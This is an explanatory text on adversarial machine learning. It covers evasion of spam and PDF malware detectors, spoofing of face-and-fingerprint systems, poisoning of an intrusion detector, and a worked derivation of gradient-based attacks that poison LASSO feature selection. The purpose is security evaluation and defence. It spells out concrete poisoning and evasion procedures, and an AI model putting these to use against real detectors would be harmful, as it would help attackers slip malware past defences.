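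This is probably because the model spread its weight over more words, like the second filter in the constructed example. But the result does not show that logistic regression is generally safer. Lowd and Meek found that an attacker sending test emails could defeat a logistic regression filter faster than a naive Bayes filter, though they did not compare it with an SVM. How evenly a classifier spreads its weights also depends on its settings and the words available to it, and researchers later made resistance to attack a part of feature selection.

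### Faking one biometric trait

The second experiment concerns an access system that checks a person's face and fingerprint. Many designers believed such systems were safer than those that check a single trait, because an impostor would have to fake both.

The system gives each trait a matching score for its similarity to the stored template of the person the user claims to be. It then computes a likelihood ratio:

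p(scores | genuine user) ÷ p(scores | impostor)

The system accepts the user if the ratio reaches a threshold t. Biggio and colleagues treat the two scores as independent within each class, so the ratio is the product of one ratio for the face and one for the fingerprint. This makes the system vulnerable, because a high ratio for one can outweigh a low ratio for the other. Suppose an impostor's fake fingerprint gets a score that is 5,000 times as likely for a genuine user as for an impostor, while her own face gets a score that is 50 times as likely for an impostor. The product is 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100, so a system with a threshold of 10 would accept her.

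The simulated impostor knows whom she wants to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but she doesn't know how it combines the scores. She can fake only one trait, but she does so perfectly. To simulate a fake fingerprint, Biggio and colleagues could therefore replace an impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's. They used a public set of scores from 517 people, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores for each person.

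The system checked both face and fingerprint, but an impostor could get in by faking only one. At a threshold where the system accepts 90% of genuine users and, without fakes, one impostor in 1,000, an impostor got in about 10% of the time with a perfect fake face and about 70% of the time with a perfect fake fingerprint.

The size of the effect depends on the assumption of perfect fakes. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, had already tested the assumption on data that included real fakes. They confirmed that an impostor can defeat such a system by faking one trait, but found that the assumption can be too pessimistic. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, then developed a more flexible model, in which a fake's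 score is a mixture of a genuine user's score and an impostor's:

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1, and a perfect fake always has α = 1. The researchers estimated the distribution of α from real fakes. Its mean was 0.91 for one set of photographs taken with the victim's cooperation, but only 0.38 for a group of wearable masks and photographs taken without cooperation. A designer can also simulate fakes that nobody has made yet by varying the distribution.

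They then tried the likelihood-ratio rule on two newer collections of actual fakes, with the threshold set to reject 2% of genuine users. The system accepted 37.8% of the fake fingerprints on average and 3.1% of the fake faces. These figures can't be compared directly with the 70% and 10% from 2014, because the data and the threshold differ. The people whose fingerprints were copied had also cooperated, which few victims would do. But the main finding still holds, at least for fingerprints, because a system that accepts more than a third of impostors who present one fake fingerprint is not secure.

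The 2016 results also show that excessive pessimism can lead to a worse design, because a system built to resist an attack that rarely occurs may do worse against the attacks that do occur. Biggio and colleagues tested a version of the likelihood ratio rule that other researchers had adapted to resist perfect fakes. It accepted 49.8% of the actual fake fingerprints, more than the ordinary rule did, though both figures varied widely between runs.

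### Poisoning an intrusion detector

In the third experiment, the attacker poisons the network intrusion detector from the previous section by planting harmless shuffled packets with the same features as her later intrusions. She knows which features the detector uses and that it learns only from normal traffic, but she doesn't have its training data or parameters.

The detector is an SVM with a setting, γ (gamma), that controls how far each training packet's influence on classification extends. When γ is large, a training packet affects the classification only of packets very similar to it. Lowering γ extends its influence to less similar packets and blends it with that of many other training packets.

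Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets that a web server received on one day in 2006. They tested it on 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 packets from real intrusions. They then added attack packets to the training data until these made up half of it. They stopped there because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

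Without poisoning, a γ of 0.5 gave slightly better results than a γ of 0.01. With poisoning, the detector with a γ of 0.5 deteriorated abruptly and became the worse of the two once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets. The detector with a γ of 0.01 performed almost as well as before until attack packets exceeded 30% of the training data, and then declined only slightly.

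The attack packets look very different from normal traffic. With a large γ, the detector treats the area immediately around each training packet as normal, including the area around each planted packet, where the later intrusions fall. If γ is small, the thousands of genuine packets outweigh the few planted ones, and the detector still classifies the region around the intrusions as abnormal. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend the smaller value, unless the designer has good reason to think that nobody could plant more than 1% of the training data.

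### Reading a security evaluation curve

The spam and intrusion experiments both produce a security evaluation curve, which plots the system's performance against the strength of the attack, such as the number of words changed or the poisoned fraction. At zero strength, the curve gives the result of an ordinary test. At higher strengths, it shows how much performance remains under attack.

If one system's curve lies above another's throughout, the choice is easy, as it was for the spam filter. When two curves cross, as they do for the intrusion detector, the designer has to judge how strong an attack is likely to be, which depends on the application. For example, fifty changed words may be too many for a short advertisement but easy to hide at the bottom of a long newsletter.

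Each curve also holds the attacker's knowledge fixed, so Biggio and Roli advise designers to repeat the evaluation under different assumptions about it. The share of malicious samples that are manipulated is also fixed. In the spam experiment, every spam email was manipulated, so the filters would do better on real email, where some spammers don't try to evade them.

Testing a defence against attacks of only one strength can make it look more effective than it is. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. The attacker altered an image slightly so that the robot would mistake, say, a bottle of detergent for a cup. As a defence, the researchers had the system reject any image whose features lay far from those of all its training images. This worked against small alterations, though it caused some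 extra mistakes when there was no attack. It failed against larger ones because the altered detergent's features became indistinguishable from those of a cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

The curve also doesn't show how the system would perform against attacks that the designer did not simulate. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear SVM. They suspected that the classifier was robust because an attacker could not easily invert its complicated transformation of the features.

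Biggio and Roli recount that their group got around this by using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each feature. The attacker makes the small change that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, without needing to invert the transformation. The group used this method to evade nonlinear SVMs and neural networks, and Šrndić and Laskov then used it to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable after all. Their first attack had been suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that a nonlinear one was secure.

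A measured curve is therefore an optimistic estimate of performance against the best possible attack. True worst-case performance may lie anywhere below it. The spam experiment is an exception because the designer can calculate the best attack on a linear filter exactly.

Even an exact curve describes only the data used to produce it, a limitation that Biggio and colleagues consider intrinsic to their method. Mathematical analysis could in principle give more general results, but it requires a complete model of both the problem and the attacker's behaviour, which they consider very difficult to build for a real system.

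## Searching a system's components for attacks not yet seen

A simulation can only measure an attack that the designer has thought of. To find others before an attacker does, the designer can go through the system one component at a time and apply the attacker model to each. Roli and colleagues point out that an attacker can target every step in the design of a pattern recognition system. This suggests five questions to ask about a component:

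1. What data reach it?
2. Who can influence those data?
3. What would an attacker gain by influencing them?
4. What would she have to know?
5. Does she have an easier way to get the same result?

The Cagliari papers mention all of these points but do not present them as a procedure, so the ordered list is a reconstruction from those papers.

If no outsider can influence the data that reach a component, the designer can skip the remaining questions. The question about easier routes follows from the assumption that the attacker is rational, so she won't plant hundreds of files over several months if one malformed file gets her the same result.

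Even an attacker who can only send queries needs some knowledge of the system. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behavior. Adding code that never runs has no effect on such a detector, so the attacker must at least find out what kind of features it uses.

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022) sets out a similar method for databases that use machine learning internally. The designer identifies the machine learning components, the new flows of information they create and any loss of worst-case guarantees. She then checks whether the preconditions for an attack hold, such as whether an attacker can choose a component's inputs. Finally, she works out how the attacker could exploit this in a particular setting, such as one where attacker and victim use the same database at the same time. This method starts from the machine learning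 components, while the five questions apply equally to components that involve no learning.

### A detector of malicious PDF files

A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and images, and keywords that describe them. Some objects contain scripts, which criminals use to exploit flaws in PDF readers. Suppose an organisation runs a detector in which a parser splits each file into its objects and an extractor counts the keywords. Feature selection keeps the most useful keywords, and training gives each a weight. The detector blocks any file whose score exceeds a threshold, and users can report its mistakes. Every month the operator repeats feature selection and training on files collected from the internet and from users.

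For an attacker who wants her malicious files to get through, the questions lead to these predictions:

| Component | What outsiders can influence | Predicted attack | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| File parser | Any file they submit | Build a file that the parser misreads but the victim's PDF reader opens normally | She knows of a difference between the parser and the reader, or finds one by trial |
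| Keyword extraction | The objects in those files | Hide malicious content in a harmless file, so that the keyword counts barely change | She knows what kind of features the detector uses, and the content still works |
| Feature selection | The files in the training collection | Plant files that cause the selection to discard informative keywords | Her files enter the collection with the labels she needs, and she knows the selection method and has surrogate data |
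| Training | The same files, reduced to the selected keywords | Plant files that lower the weights of suspicious keywords | As for feature selection, and she knows the learning algorithm and can predict which keywords will remain |
| Decision threshold | The scores of the files they submit | Edit a malicious file until its score falls below the threshold | She sees a score or a verdict, can submit many versions, and can edit the file without breaking it |
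| User feedback | The reports | Report malicious files as harmless before the next retraining | She can open accounts, and nobody checks the reports |

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a 2014 case study, examined a close parallel to the threshold attack in a real service, PDFrate, a website that estimated how likely a submitted PDF file was to be malicious. The attacker modifies her file to lower this estimate while keeping the malicious part working, and the study varied how much she knew. A numerical score helps her more than a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless", because she can see whether each edit brought her closer to the threshold.

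Asking what data are used to set the threshold also reveals a less obvious attack. Suppose the operator recalculates the threshold every month so that the detector blocks 1% of the harmless files in the collection. With 10,000 harmless files, it blocks the 100 with the highest scores. An attacker then plants 100 harmless files so full of scripts that they score higher than all the others. At the next recalculation, the detector can block 101 of the 10,100 harmless files. Her files take up 100 of those places, so the threshold rises until the detector blocks only one of the original harmless files. Any malicious file that scores between the old and new thresholds will then get through, even if the weights stay the same. The attacker doesn't need to fool whoever labels the files, because hers are harmless.

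### Programming errors and weaknesses in learning

In a 2014 paper on design issues, Roli and colleagues distinguish two ways to evade a complex system. An attacker can exploit trivial flaws in its untrained components, such as parsing errors during pre-processing, or subtler weaknesses in its learning algorithms. In the PDF detector, the parser and keyword extractor are untrained. Programmers wrote their rules, which stay the same whatever files the operator collects.

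Attackers have evaded PDF detectors by exploiting their untrained parts. Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2015), in *An Evasion Resilient Approach to the Detection of Malicious PDF Files*, report that it was easy to bypass the best detectors of the time by exploiting parsing errors or incomplete extraction of information. One technique, reverse mimicry, hides malicious content in a harmless file instead of making a malicious file look harmless. The file keeps the structure of an ordinary document, so it completely evaded detectors that looked only at structure. Maiorca and colleagues built a detector that did significantly better against it.

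Retraining doesn't repair a flaw of this kind, because the detector can't count a script that the parser never finds. The operator has to correct the parser, and can look for such errors without an attacker model by checking whether the parser and common PDF readers interpret the same files the same way. A weakness in learning is harder to find because the software may be working as its programmers intended. The planted files in the threshold example, for instance, caused no software error. Finding such a weakness usually requires a simulated attack, and fixing it may require different data or a different algorithm.

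Some weaknesses fit neither description well. A detector that uses only a file's structure may parse every file correctly and still miss reverse mimicry, because its designer chose features that don't capture the malicious content. The learning components also contain ordinary software bugs. *Summoning Demons* (2017) examines such bugs and mentions numbers too large for the software to store and values that are not numbers.

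*Summoning Demons* also describes feature extraction as the only point of contact between a system's internal components and the outside world, so that every external attack must exploit a vulnerability there. This is too strong for the PDF detector. A planted file can mislead the feature selection without exploiting a flaw in the parser or the extractor, and users' reports bypass the extractor altogether. Parsing errors can still do a lot of damage, because the extractor passes corrupted information to everything after it, and some let an attacker run her own code on the machine.

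The search can only cover the components on the designer's list. *Summoning Demons* notes that engineers usually train a model separately and must then store and transfer it, which gives an attacker an opportunity that the table of six components leaves out. Roli and colleagues' framework covers manipulated data but excludes physical equipment such as sensors, so a designer who follows it would need to examine that equipment separately.

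For the PDF detector, the designer would normally start with the parser, since an attacker who can hide a script from it has little reason to poison anything. But a vandal who wants the detector to block a company's legitimate invoices gains nothing by hiding a script. She could instead plant malicious files that resemble the invoices.

### Why feature selection stands out

Feature selection is an attractive target because it learns from data that outsiders can supply and every later step depends on the features it chooses. Later steps also depend on the parser, but outsiders can't change how the parser works by contributing files. They can influence the training, but if they poison the weights, the operator can still fit better ones to the same keywords.

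Suppose the extractor counts 100 keywords and the feature selection keeps 20. If planted files cause the selection to drop the keyword that marks scripts, training can't give that keyword a weight, and recalculating the threshold won't bring it back. Users may report the malicious files that get through, but the detector will learn from them using only the 20 selected keywords. Even retraining on clean files won't restore the missing keyword unless the operator also repeats the selection.

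The damage depends on how well the remaining keywords identify malicious files. These files often contain an instruction to run a script as soon as they are opened. If the selection keeps the keyword for that instruction, losing the keyword for scripts may matter little, and an attacker would have to make the selection drop a whole group of related keywords. Xiao and colleagues found that feature selection can be this fragile. Poisoning less than 5% of the training data made one popular method choose features almost at random.

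### Combining attacks

Examining components one by one can miss an attack that uses several of them. In 2013, Roli and colleagues suggested that attackers might combine carefully designed attacks on feature selection, classifier training and clustering (grouping similar items without using labels). Each attack would be hard to spot because it would affect its component only slightly, but together they could seriously compromise the system. Roli and colleagues did not test this idea.

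In a constructed example, the PDF detector blocks files that score above 4.0, and a malicious file scores 5.0. The attacker hides one keyword from the extractor, which lowers the score by 0.4. Planted files make the feature selection drop another keyword, which lowers the score by another 0.4. They also reduce the remaining weights, which lowers it by 0.3. The file now scores 3.9 and gets through. Any one of these changes alone would have left it at 4.6 or higher. An operator who investigates a component only when it shifts scores by more than 0.5 would find nothing wrong.

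Duddu and colleagues, whose 2026 study of collusion described attackers by their roles, offer a method for predicting which attacks will help each other. For each attack, they list what it changes and what its success depends on. They predict that two attacks can usefully collude if one increases something the other benefits from, and that collusion won't help if one increases something that hinders the other. If the lists have nothing in common, the method makes no prediction.

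For example, poisoning can add rare kinds of sample to the training data. Models tend to memorise rare samples individually and classify them less reliably. The method therefore predicts that poisoning will help an attacker evade the model or find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Poisoning should hinder an attacker trying to copy the model, because the copy will reproduce the rare cases badly.

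Duddu and colleagues found that their method could explain the combinations in 28 earlier papers on poisoning and 12 on attacks against trained models. This is weak support, because they had taken some of the underlying relationships from the same papers. Their experiments on five untried combinations are a better test, and the results matched the predictions in all five.

One of these was the experiment in which models copied from the target helped an attacker infer the proportion of men in the target's training photographs. In three others, an attacker with full access to a model reconstructed some of its training data and gave them to a partner, who used them in place of some of her own data to train models that imitate the target. This improved her guesses about the make-up of the training data, in the best case from 63% correct to 88%. It also modestly improved her guesses about sensitive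 attributes such as a person's sex.

The remaining partner wanted to know which records the model had been trained on. At a fixed, low rate of false alarms, she identified 1.5% of them using only her own data and 3.5% after replacing half of it with reconstructed records. When she replaced three quarters, the figure fell to 2.1%. Duddu and colleagues suspect that errors in the reconstructed records accumulate, so using more of these records can make the attack less effective.

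The fifth experiment tested the prediction that poisoning hinders copying. On photographs in 100 classes, poisoning reduced the agreement between the original model and a copy made with 25,000 queries from 67% of test images to between 38% and 41%. But it also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34% or less, so the copy may have been worse because the original had become erratic rather than because of rare samples.

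Duddu and colleagues call their method heuristic, and they acknowledge that it relies on correlations and that five cases can't establish how well it works in general. They studied whether one attack makes another more effective. Roli and colleagues had suggested that several weak attacks could escape notice together, but none of the five experiments tested this possibility.

Matching what one attack produces with what another needs is still useful for the PDF detector. The attack on feature selection requires surrogate data, and an attacker who submits many files and records the verdicts gets labelled data as a by-product. The attack also requires planted files to carry the right labels. If antivirus software labels the collection and has a parsing error of its own, the attacker can use that error to get a malicious file labelled as harmless. A designer can look for such links by asking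 which other attack would supply each entry in the preconditions column.

### Deciding which attacks to test first

The search may produce more candidates than a designer has time to simulate. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a method for ranking them. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about it with one type of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Software then gives each attack on a prepared list a risk score from 0 to 10, based on three quantities:

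- **Feasibility** is the degree to which the system meets the attack's preconditions. The owner's answers give each precondition a value between 0 and 1. FRAME multiplies these values, takes the logarithm and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Success rate** comes from a database of published attacks. If none matches the system exactly, FRAME averages the results of less similar ones and gives more weight to the closer matches.
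- **Impact** rises with the number of harms the attack causes and with how serious the owner considers each of them.

For an attack carried out entirely by computer, the score is

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

with a maximum of 10. If the attacker could also act physically, for instance by altering a road sign in front of a camera, FRAME calculates the likelihood of success for each route and combines them. Suppose that editing a PDF file until it passes has a feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9. Its risk is 6.5. If poisoning the feature selection has the same impact but a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.6, its risk is 2.7, and the designer would test the editing attack first.

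Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems. The one most like the PDF detector looks for malware and phishing in email, and its attacker can send messages and see which ones arrive. The top five attacks for this system were three forms of evasion, with scores from 6.5 to 7.5, followed by two privacy attacks. By contrast, the two highest-ranked attacks were both forms of poisoning for a system that directs traffic in a mobile network and retrains on data from users' devices. Outsiders can test files against the PDF detector, as with the email system, and can also contribute to its training data, as with the mobile network system. Its ranking would depend heavily on how easily planted files enter the training data.

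The evidence that FRAME ranks attacks correctly is limited. People who worked on each of the six systems largely agreed that the five attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most significant risks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. Shapira and colleagues describe this as independent agreement, but the experts had seen FRAME's rankings before they gave their ratings. It would have been a stronger test to have the experts rank the attacks themselves first, or to compare FRAME's scores with the results of attacks on the six systems. FRAME's database may also contain errors. A language model extracted its records from published papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8.

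The scores are also easy to misread because FRAME rescales feasibility relative to the other attacks on the list. The ranking shows which attacks on a system are more urgent than others, but the most feasible attack gets a 1 even if it is difficult, so a high score doesn't prove that the system is easy to attack. FRAME also accounts for the effort and resources an attack requires only through its preconditions, without scoring them separately. The experts recommended adding a question about the number of queries, because an attack that needs many is more likely to be noticed.

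Shapira and colleagues also show how a defence could change the ranking. For a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site, the top risk, at 5.98, was an attacker who keeps rewriting a review until it ranks well. They assumed that training the model on examples of such attacks would reduce the success rate to 30%, so they multiplied the risk score by 0.3 and got 1.8. This put the attack below several others, including one that slows the system down, which scored 2.85. But the original score already includes a success rate, which the new rate should replace. If the original rate was 60%, for example, the new score should be half of 5.98, or 2.99, and the attack would stay at the top.

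FRAME can't discover new attacks, because it ranks only those on its list and takes their success rates from the literature. A designer who has found a new attack, such as planting harmless files to raise the PDF detector's threshold, would have to add it to the list, judge how far the system meets the attack's preconditions and estimate its success rate by simulation.

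## How poisoned training data can control feature selection

Xiao and colleagues applied the attacker model to feature selection and worked out which training points an attacker would add. The attacker knows the features and the selection algorithm, has either the real training data or surrogate data, and can add a limited number of points. Her goal can take three forms.

### What an attacker gains by changing the selected features

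An attacker who wants to violate integrity needs the detector to keep working for everyone else. She therefore changes the selected subset only slightly, in a way that makes her own files easier to disguise later. A spammer might stop the filter from selecting the words she uses most, or get it to select features she can easily change. If a PDF detector relied on whether a file names its author, an attacker could add a name in a few seconds without affecting the script inside. In this kind of targeted attack, she first poisons the selection and then evades the resulting detector.

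An attacker who wants to violate availability tries to make the system select the subset of features that predicts worst on new data. She doesn't care which features it contains, so the attack is indiscriminate.

The third possibility is a privacy attack, in which an attacker who worked out which features a system selected might infer something about its training data or users. For example, if a hospital's model selected the name of a rare drug, some of the hospital's patients probably took it. Xiao and colleagues include this speculative scenario only for completeness. They point out that small changes in the data often change which features an algorithm selects, which makes the process hard to reverse-engineer. They also suggest studying whether this instability protects the people in the data.

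Xiao and colleagues worked out only the availability attack in full. The integrity attack uses much the same mathematics with a different objective.

### How LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net select features

Selecting words by information gain, as the spam filter's designer did earlier, means scoring each feature before training. Embedded methods instead select features as part of training. Xiao and colleagues attacked three of these: LASSO (short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), ridge regression and the elastic net. All three fit a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, by minimising

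L = (1/n) Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

Here n is the number of training points and yᵢ is the label of point i, which is +1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones. The first part of L is the average squared error, halved to simplify the algebra. The second part penalises large weights, and the designer chooses λ (lambda) to set how heavily. The methods differ only in the penalty Ω:

| Method | Penalty Ω(w) |
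|---|---|
| LASSO | Σ\|wⱼ\| |
| Ridge regression | ½ Σwⱼ² |
| Elastic net | ρ Σ\|wⱼ\| + (1 − ρ) ½ Σwⱼ², with ρ between 0 and 1 |

Ideally the penalty would count the nonzero weights, but finding the best subset takes too long when there are many features. LASSO's penalty is a workable substitute because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features. Ridge regression normally leaves every weight nonzero. A designer who wants k features can rank them by absolute weight and keep the top k.

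A made-up example shows where the zeros come from. A PDF detector with two features learns from 20 labelled files. Feature 1 is +1 if the file contains a script and −1 if it doesn't. Feature 2 is +1 if the file names no author and −1 if it does. The detector has no constant b, and λ is 0.3.

| Number of files | Feature 1 matches the label | Feature 2 matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes |
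| 8 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |

Feature 1 matches the label in 18 files and fails in 2, so its correlation with the label, meaning the average of feature times label, is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. For feature 2 it is (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. The features agree with each other in 10 files and disagree in 10, so they are uncorrelated, and the learner can choose each weight separately. For a feature with correlation c, it minimises

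½w² − cw + 0.3|w|

Raising feature 2's weight from 0 to 0.01 would reduce the squared-error part by about 0.002 but add 0.003 to the penalty. Larger weights do no better, and negative ones are worse, so the weight stays at exactly 0. For feature 1, raising the weight from 0 at first reduces the squared-error part by 0.8 per unit of weight and adds 0.3 per unit to the penalty. The reduction per unit shrinks as the weight grows and equals the added penalty at a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. LASSO therefore gives the features weights of 0.5 and 0.

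The ridge penalty, by contrast, is very small near zero. A weight of 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.3 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.000015 and reduces the loss by 0.002, so even a weak feature gets some weight. In this example, ridge regression gives weights of 0.62 and 0.15, and an elastic net with ρ = 0.5 gives 0.57 and 0.04.

### Planting files to change the selection

Feature 2 has a correlation of 0.2, and LASSO selects it only if the correlation exceeds 0.3. Suppose an attacker can plant files that name no author and that the system labels as malicious. Suppose also that the parser can't tell whether these files contain a script, so it records 0 for that feature. Each planted file then has features (0, 1) and label +1. Because feature 1 is 0 in these files, the two features remain uncorrelated. Two such files raise feature 2's correlation from 4/20 to 6/22, or 0.27, which isn't enough. A third raises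 it to 7/23, or 0.304, and LASSO selects the feature.

She can do better by planting just two malicious files that contain no script, which have features (−1, 1). Feature 2's correlation with the label is still only 0.27, but the planted files weaken feature 1's correlation with the label and make the two features disagree more often. LASSO responds to the correlation that remains after accounting for feature 1, which is now 0.303 for feature 2.

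In both cases feature 2 gets a weight below 0.005, so feature 1 still decides every classification. If the designer trains another classifier on the selected features, that classifier may give feature 2 more weight. Otherwise the attacker has to plant more files. With seven of the script-free files, feature 2's weight exceeds feature 1's, and adding an author's name is then enough to get a malicious file past the classifier. With nine, which make up 31% of the training data, LASSO drops feature 1 altogether. The attacker needs such a large share because the example has one very good feature and no others nearly as good.

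To choose these files, the attacker has to know that feature 2 is close to the threshold. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that an attack's success can depend on this kind of knowledge. It constructs a LASSO feature selection problem that very probably withstands any attacker who can't see the training data, while an attacker who can see the data succeeds by looking for the unstable feature.

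### A problem with two levels

With two features, an attacker can compare a few kinds of file by hand. With a hundred, she needs a systematic way to find the best point to plant. Because the learner refits its weights after she has acted, Xiao and colleagues write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. For a single planted point x_c with a fixed label, the attacker solves

maximise over x_c: W = (1/m) Σ ½(f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)² + λΩ(w)

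where w and b minimise L on the surrogate data plus x_c

The hats mark the m points of surrogate data, or of the real training data if the attacker has it. The inner problem includes the planted point because the learner trains on it. W leaves it out because the attacker wants the system to fail on ordinary files, and the planted file won't be one of them.

W is the learner's own criterion, measured on clean data. The weights that the learner would choose without an attack make this quantity as low as possible, so any attack that moves the weights away from them raises W. In the example, where the attacker has the real data, the results are:

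| Planted files | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | W | Errors on the 20 clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 2 |
| Three with features (0, 1) | 0.46 | 0.004 | 0.376 | 2 |
| Two with features (−1, 1) | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.389 | 2 |
| Seven with features (−1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.490 | 8 |
| Nine with features (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.526 | 8 |

W rises in every row, but the number of errors changes only once, when the selection switches to feature 2. W is a proxy for the errors the attacker cares about, as the filter's score was for delivery to the inbox, but an attack can raise W considerably without causing any extra errors.

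### Finding the direction in which to move a point

The attacker can improve a planted point in steps by following the gradient of W, much as in evasion attacks on nonlinear classifiers. W depends on the point only through the weights, so she finds the gradient by multiplying the derivative of W with respect to the weights by the derivative of the weights with respect to the point.

W's dependence on the weights follows directly from its formula. How the weights depend on the point is harder, because the learner finds them by optimisation. Xiao and colleagues use the fact that the learner stops only when no small change in any weight would improve L. For each weight, this optimality condition is

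(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ + λr = 0

where the sum covers all the training points, including the planted one, and r is the slope of the penalty. If the attacker moves her point slightly, the learner adjusts its weights until the condition holds again. The left side is therefore zero both before and after the move, so its total change is zero, and this determines how far the weights must have shifted.

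In the example, suppose the attacker plants one file labelled malicious, with a value of a for feature 1, and that a can be any number from −1 to +1. LASSO selects only feature 1, so there is one condition:

(1/21)[20w₁ − 16 + a(aw₁ − 1)] + 0.3 = 0

At a = 0 this gives w₁ = 0.485. Differentiating the condition shows that a small increase in a raises w₁ by 0.05 times that increase. On the clean data, W changes by w₁ − 0.5 = −0.015 per unit of w₁. The gradient of W with respect to a is 0.05 × (−0.015) = −0.00075, so the attacker should lower a.

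With many features, the same step produces a set of linear equations:

(Σ + λv) ∂w/∂x_c + μ ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n)[x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c)I]

μᵀ ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n)wᵀ

Here Σ is the matrix of the average product of every pair of features over the training points, μ is the average of each feature, y_c is the label of the planted point, and I is the identity matrix. The term v comes from the penalty and is 0 for LASSO, I for ridge regression and (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net. Solving these equations once gives the effect of every feature of the planted point on every weight. The PDF detector that Xiao and colleagues attacked had 114 features, so testing a small change to each one separately would have taken 114 refits per step.

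LASSO needs extra care because its penalty has a corner at zero. The slope r is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. At exactly zero, r can be anything from −1 to +1, but the optimality condition allows only one value, so the attacker has only one gradient to consider. For feature 2 in the clean example, λr has to equal the correlation of 0.2, so r is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. After the attacker plants three files with features (0, 1), r would have to be 0.304/0.3, which is more than 1, so the weight has to move away from zero.

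### The attack as a loop

Xiao and colleagues' algorithm starts with a set of planted points whose labels stay fixed, and improves them one at a time:

1. Fit the weights on the surrogate data and all the planted points.
2. Calculate the gradient of W for one planted point.
3. Move the point in the direction of the gradient. If this takes it outside the permitted range, project it back to the nearest permitted point.
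4. Refit and check whether W has risen enough. If it hasn't, try a shorter step in the same direction.
5. Go on to the next planted point. After the last one, start again with the first, and stop when a full round barely changes W.

The published pseudocode reverses the check in step 4, accepting a step only if W has decreased. This must be a mistake, since the attacker maximises W and the algorithm moves in the direction that increases it.

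Revisiting points already in place helps because the best position for each depends on where the others are. A simpler attack that added points one by one and never moved them again could not adjust for this. Each refit is quick because the learner can start from its previous weights.

Projection matters because the attacker's best point is often at the edge of the allowed range. In the one-file example, the gradient is still negative at a = −1, so the loop would keep lowering a if the range were wider. In their PDF experiments, Xiao and colleagues limited the range by capping every keyword count at 20. Without a cap, an attacker could influence the training as much as she liked by repeating a keyword.

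The loop can also stop at a poor local maximum. If the attacker starts at a = 0, she ends up at a = −1, where W is 0.379. If she starts at a = 0.5, the gradient is slightly positive, and the loop takes her up to a = 0.98, where W is 0.37505, hardly above its clean value of 0.375. The algorithm stops there because every small move lowers W, even though a = −1 is much better for the attacker. A designer who ran the simulation only from a = 0.5 would conclude that one planted file does almost no harm.

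### Where the gradient stops being reliable

The gradient describes what happens while LASSO keeps the same set of nonzero weights, but an attack on feature selection aims to change that set. In the one-file example, feature 2 remains unselected whatever value the planted file has for it. Small changes to that value don't affect the weights, so the true gradient with respect to it is zero. The attacker therefore can't learn from the gradient how to get feature 2 selected, although planting a second file would have been enough.

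*Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) examines when a LASSO solution can be differentiated, in its case with respect to λ. The solution is differentiable everywhere except at the thresholds where a weight becomes or stops being zero. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) bases its calculation on the set of nonzero weights and must also assume that the solution is not at such a threshold.

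Xiao and colleagues' equations treat r as constant for all LASSO weights, including those at zero. That is correct for nonzero weights, since r stays at +1 or −1. But when LASSO leaves a feature out, a small move of the planted point changes r while the weight stays at zero. The equations therefore give an approximate direction rather than the exact gradient. The attack may do less damage as a result, but the approximation can't make it look stronger than it is, because step 4 refits the weights and measures W directly.

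Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, replace the absolute values, which have a corner at zero, with a smooth approximation that becomes more exact as the calculation proceeds. A feature that LASSO would leave out then has a tiny weight instead of zero, and this weight responds slightly when the attacker changes the data. The attacker can therefore see which changes would bring the feature closer to selection.

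Their attack is also a version of the integrity scenario. The attacker divides the features into those she wants to promote, suppress or leave unchanged. She seeks large weights for the first group and small weights for the second, while keeping changes to the third small so that the operator is less likely to notice. She sees the whole data set and alters existing records, including the values the model is supposed to predict, up to a limit on the total change. This makes her more powerful than an attacker who can only add points.

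Li and colleagues tested the attack on 60 gasoline samples, using LASSO to predict each sample's octane rating from its spectrum, measured at 401 wavelengths. The attacker tried to suppress two wavelengths that LASSO had relied on, keep two others unchanged and promote the rest. The attack suppressed the first two, left the next two unchanged and made two wavelengths prominent that had previously had zero weight. On test samples, the share of variation in octane ratings that the model explained fell from 98% to 69%. One small data set can't show how often such precise control is possible, especially as neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information and so are probably easy to exchange for one another.

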